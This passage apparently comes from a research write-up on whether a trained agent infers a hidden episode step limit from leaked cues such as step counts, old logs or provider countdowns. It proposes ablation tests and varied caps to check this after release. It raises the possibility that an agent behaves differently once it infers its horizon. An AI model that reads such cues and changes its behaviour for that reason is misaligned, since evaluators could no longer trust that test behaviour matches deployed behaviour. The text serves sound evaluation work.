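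A step count in a file does not reveal the random limit, but the agent may use it to form a wrong estimate of that limit. Researchers could test for this by deleting or changing the count in copies of the same run and checking whether that changes when the agent stops.

#### A new setting after training

These results apply only to the environment in which the company ran the test. After release, users may run the agent with a fixed cap of 100 steps and leave logs of earlier runs in its working directory. A provider may insert a countdown into the conversation, as Anthropic does for some models. An agent trained with a hidden horizon could still read or infer one later, and it may not have learned to behave well when it does.

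The company should therefore repeat the leakage and behavioural tests in the settings where it expects people to use the agent. If every run in a setting has the same cap, the fixed-step comparison no longer works, because all episodes at step 50 have the same time left. The company would have to vary the cap between test runs and keep the rest of the setting unchanged. It would also have to give each run past logs that match its cap, since the agent could learn the cap from them.
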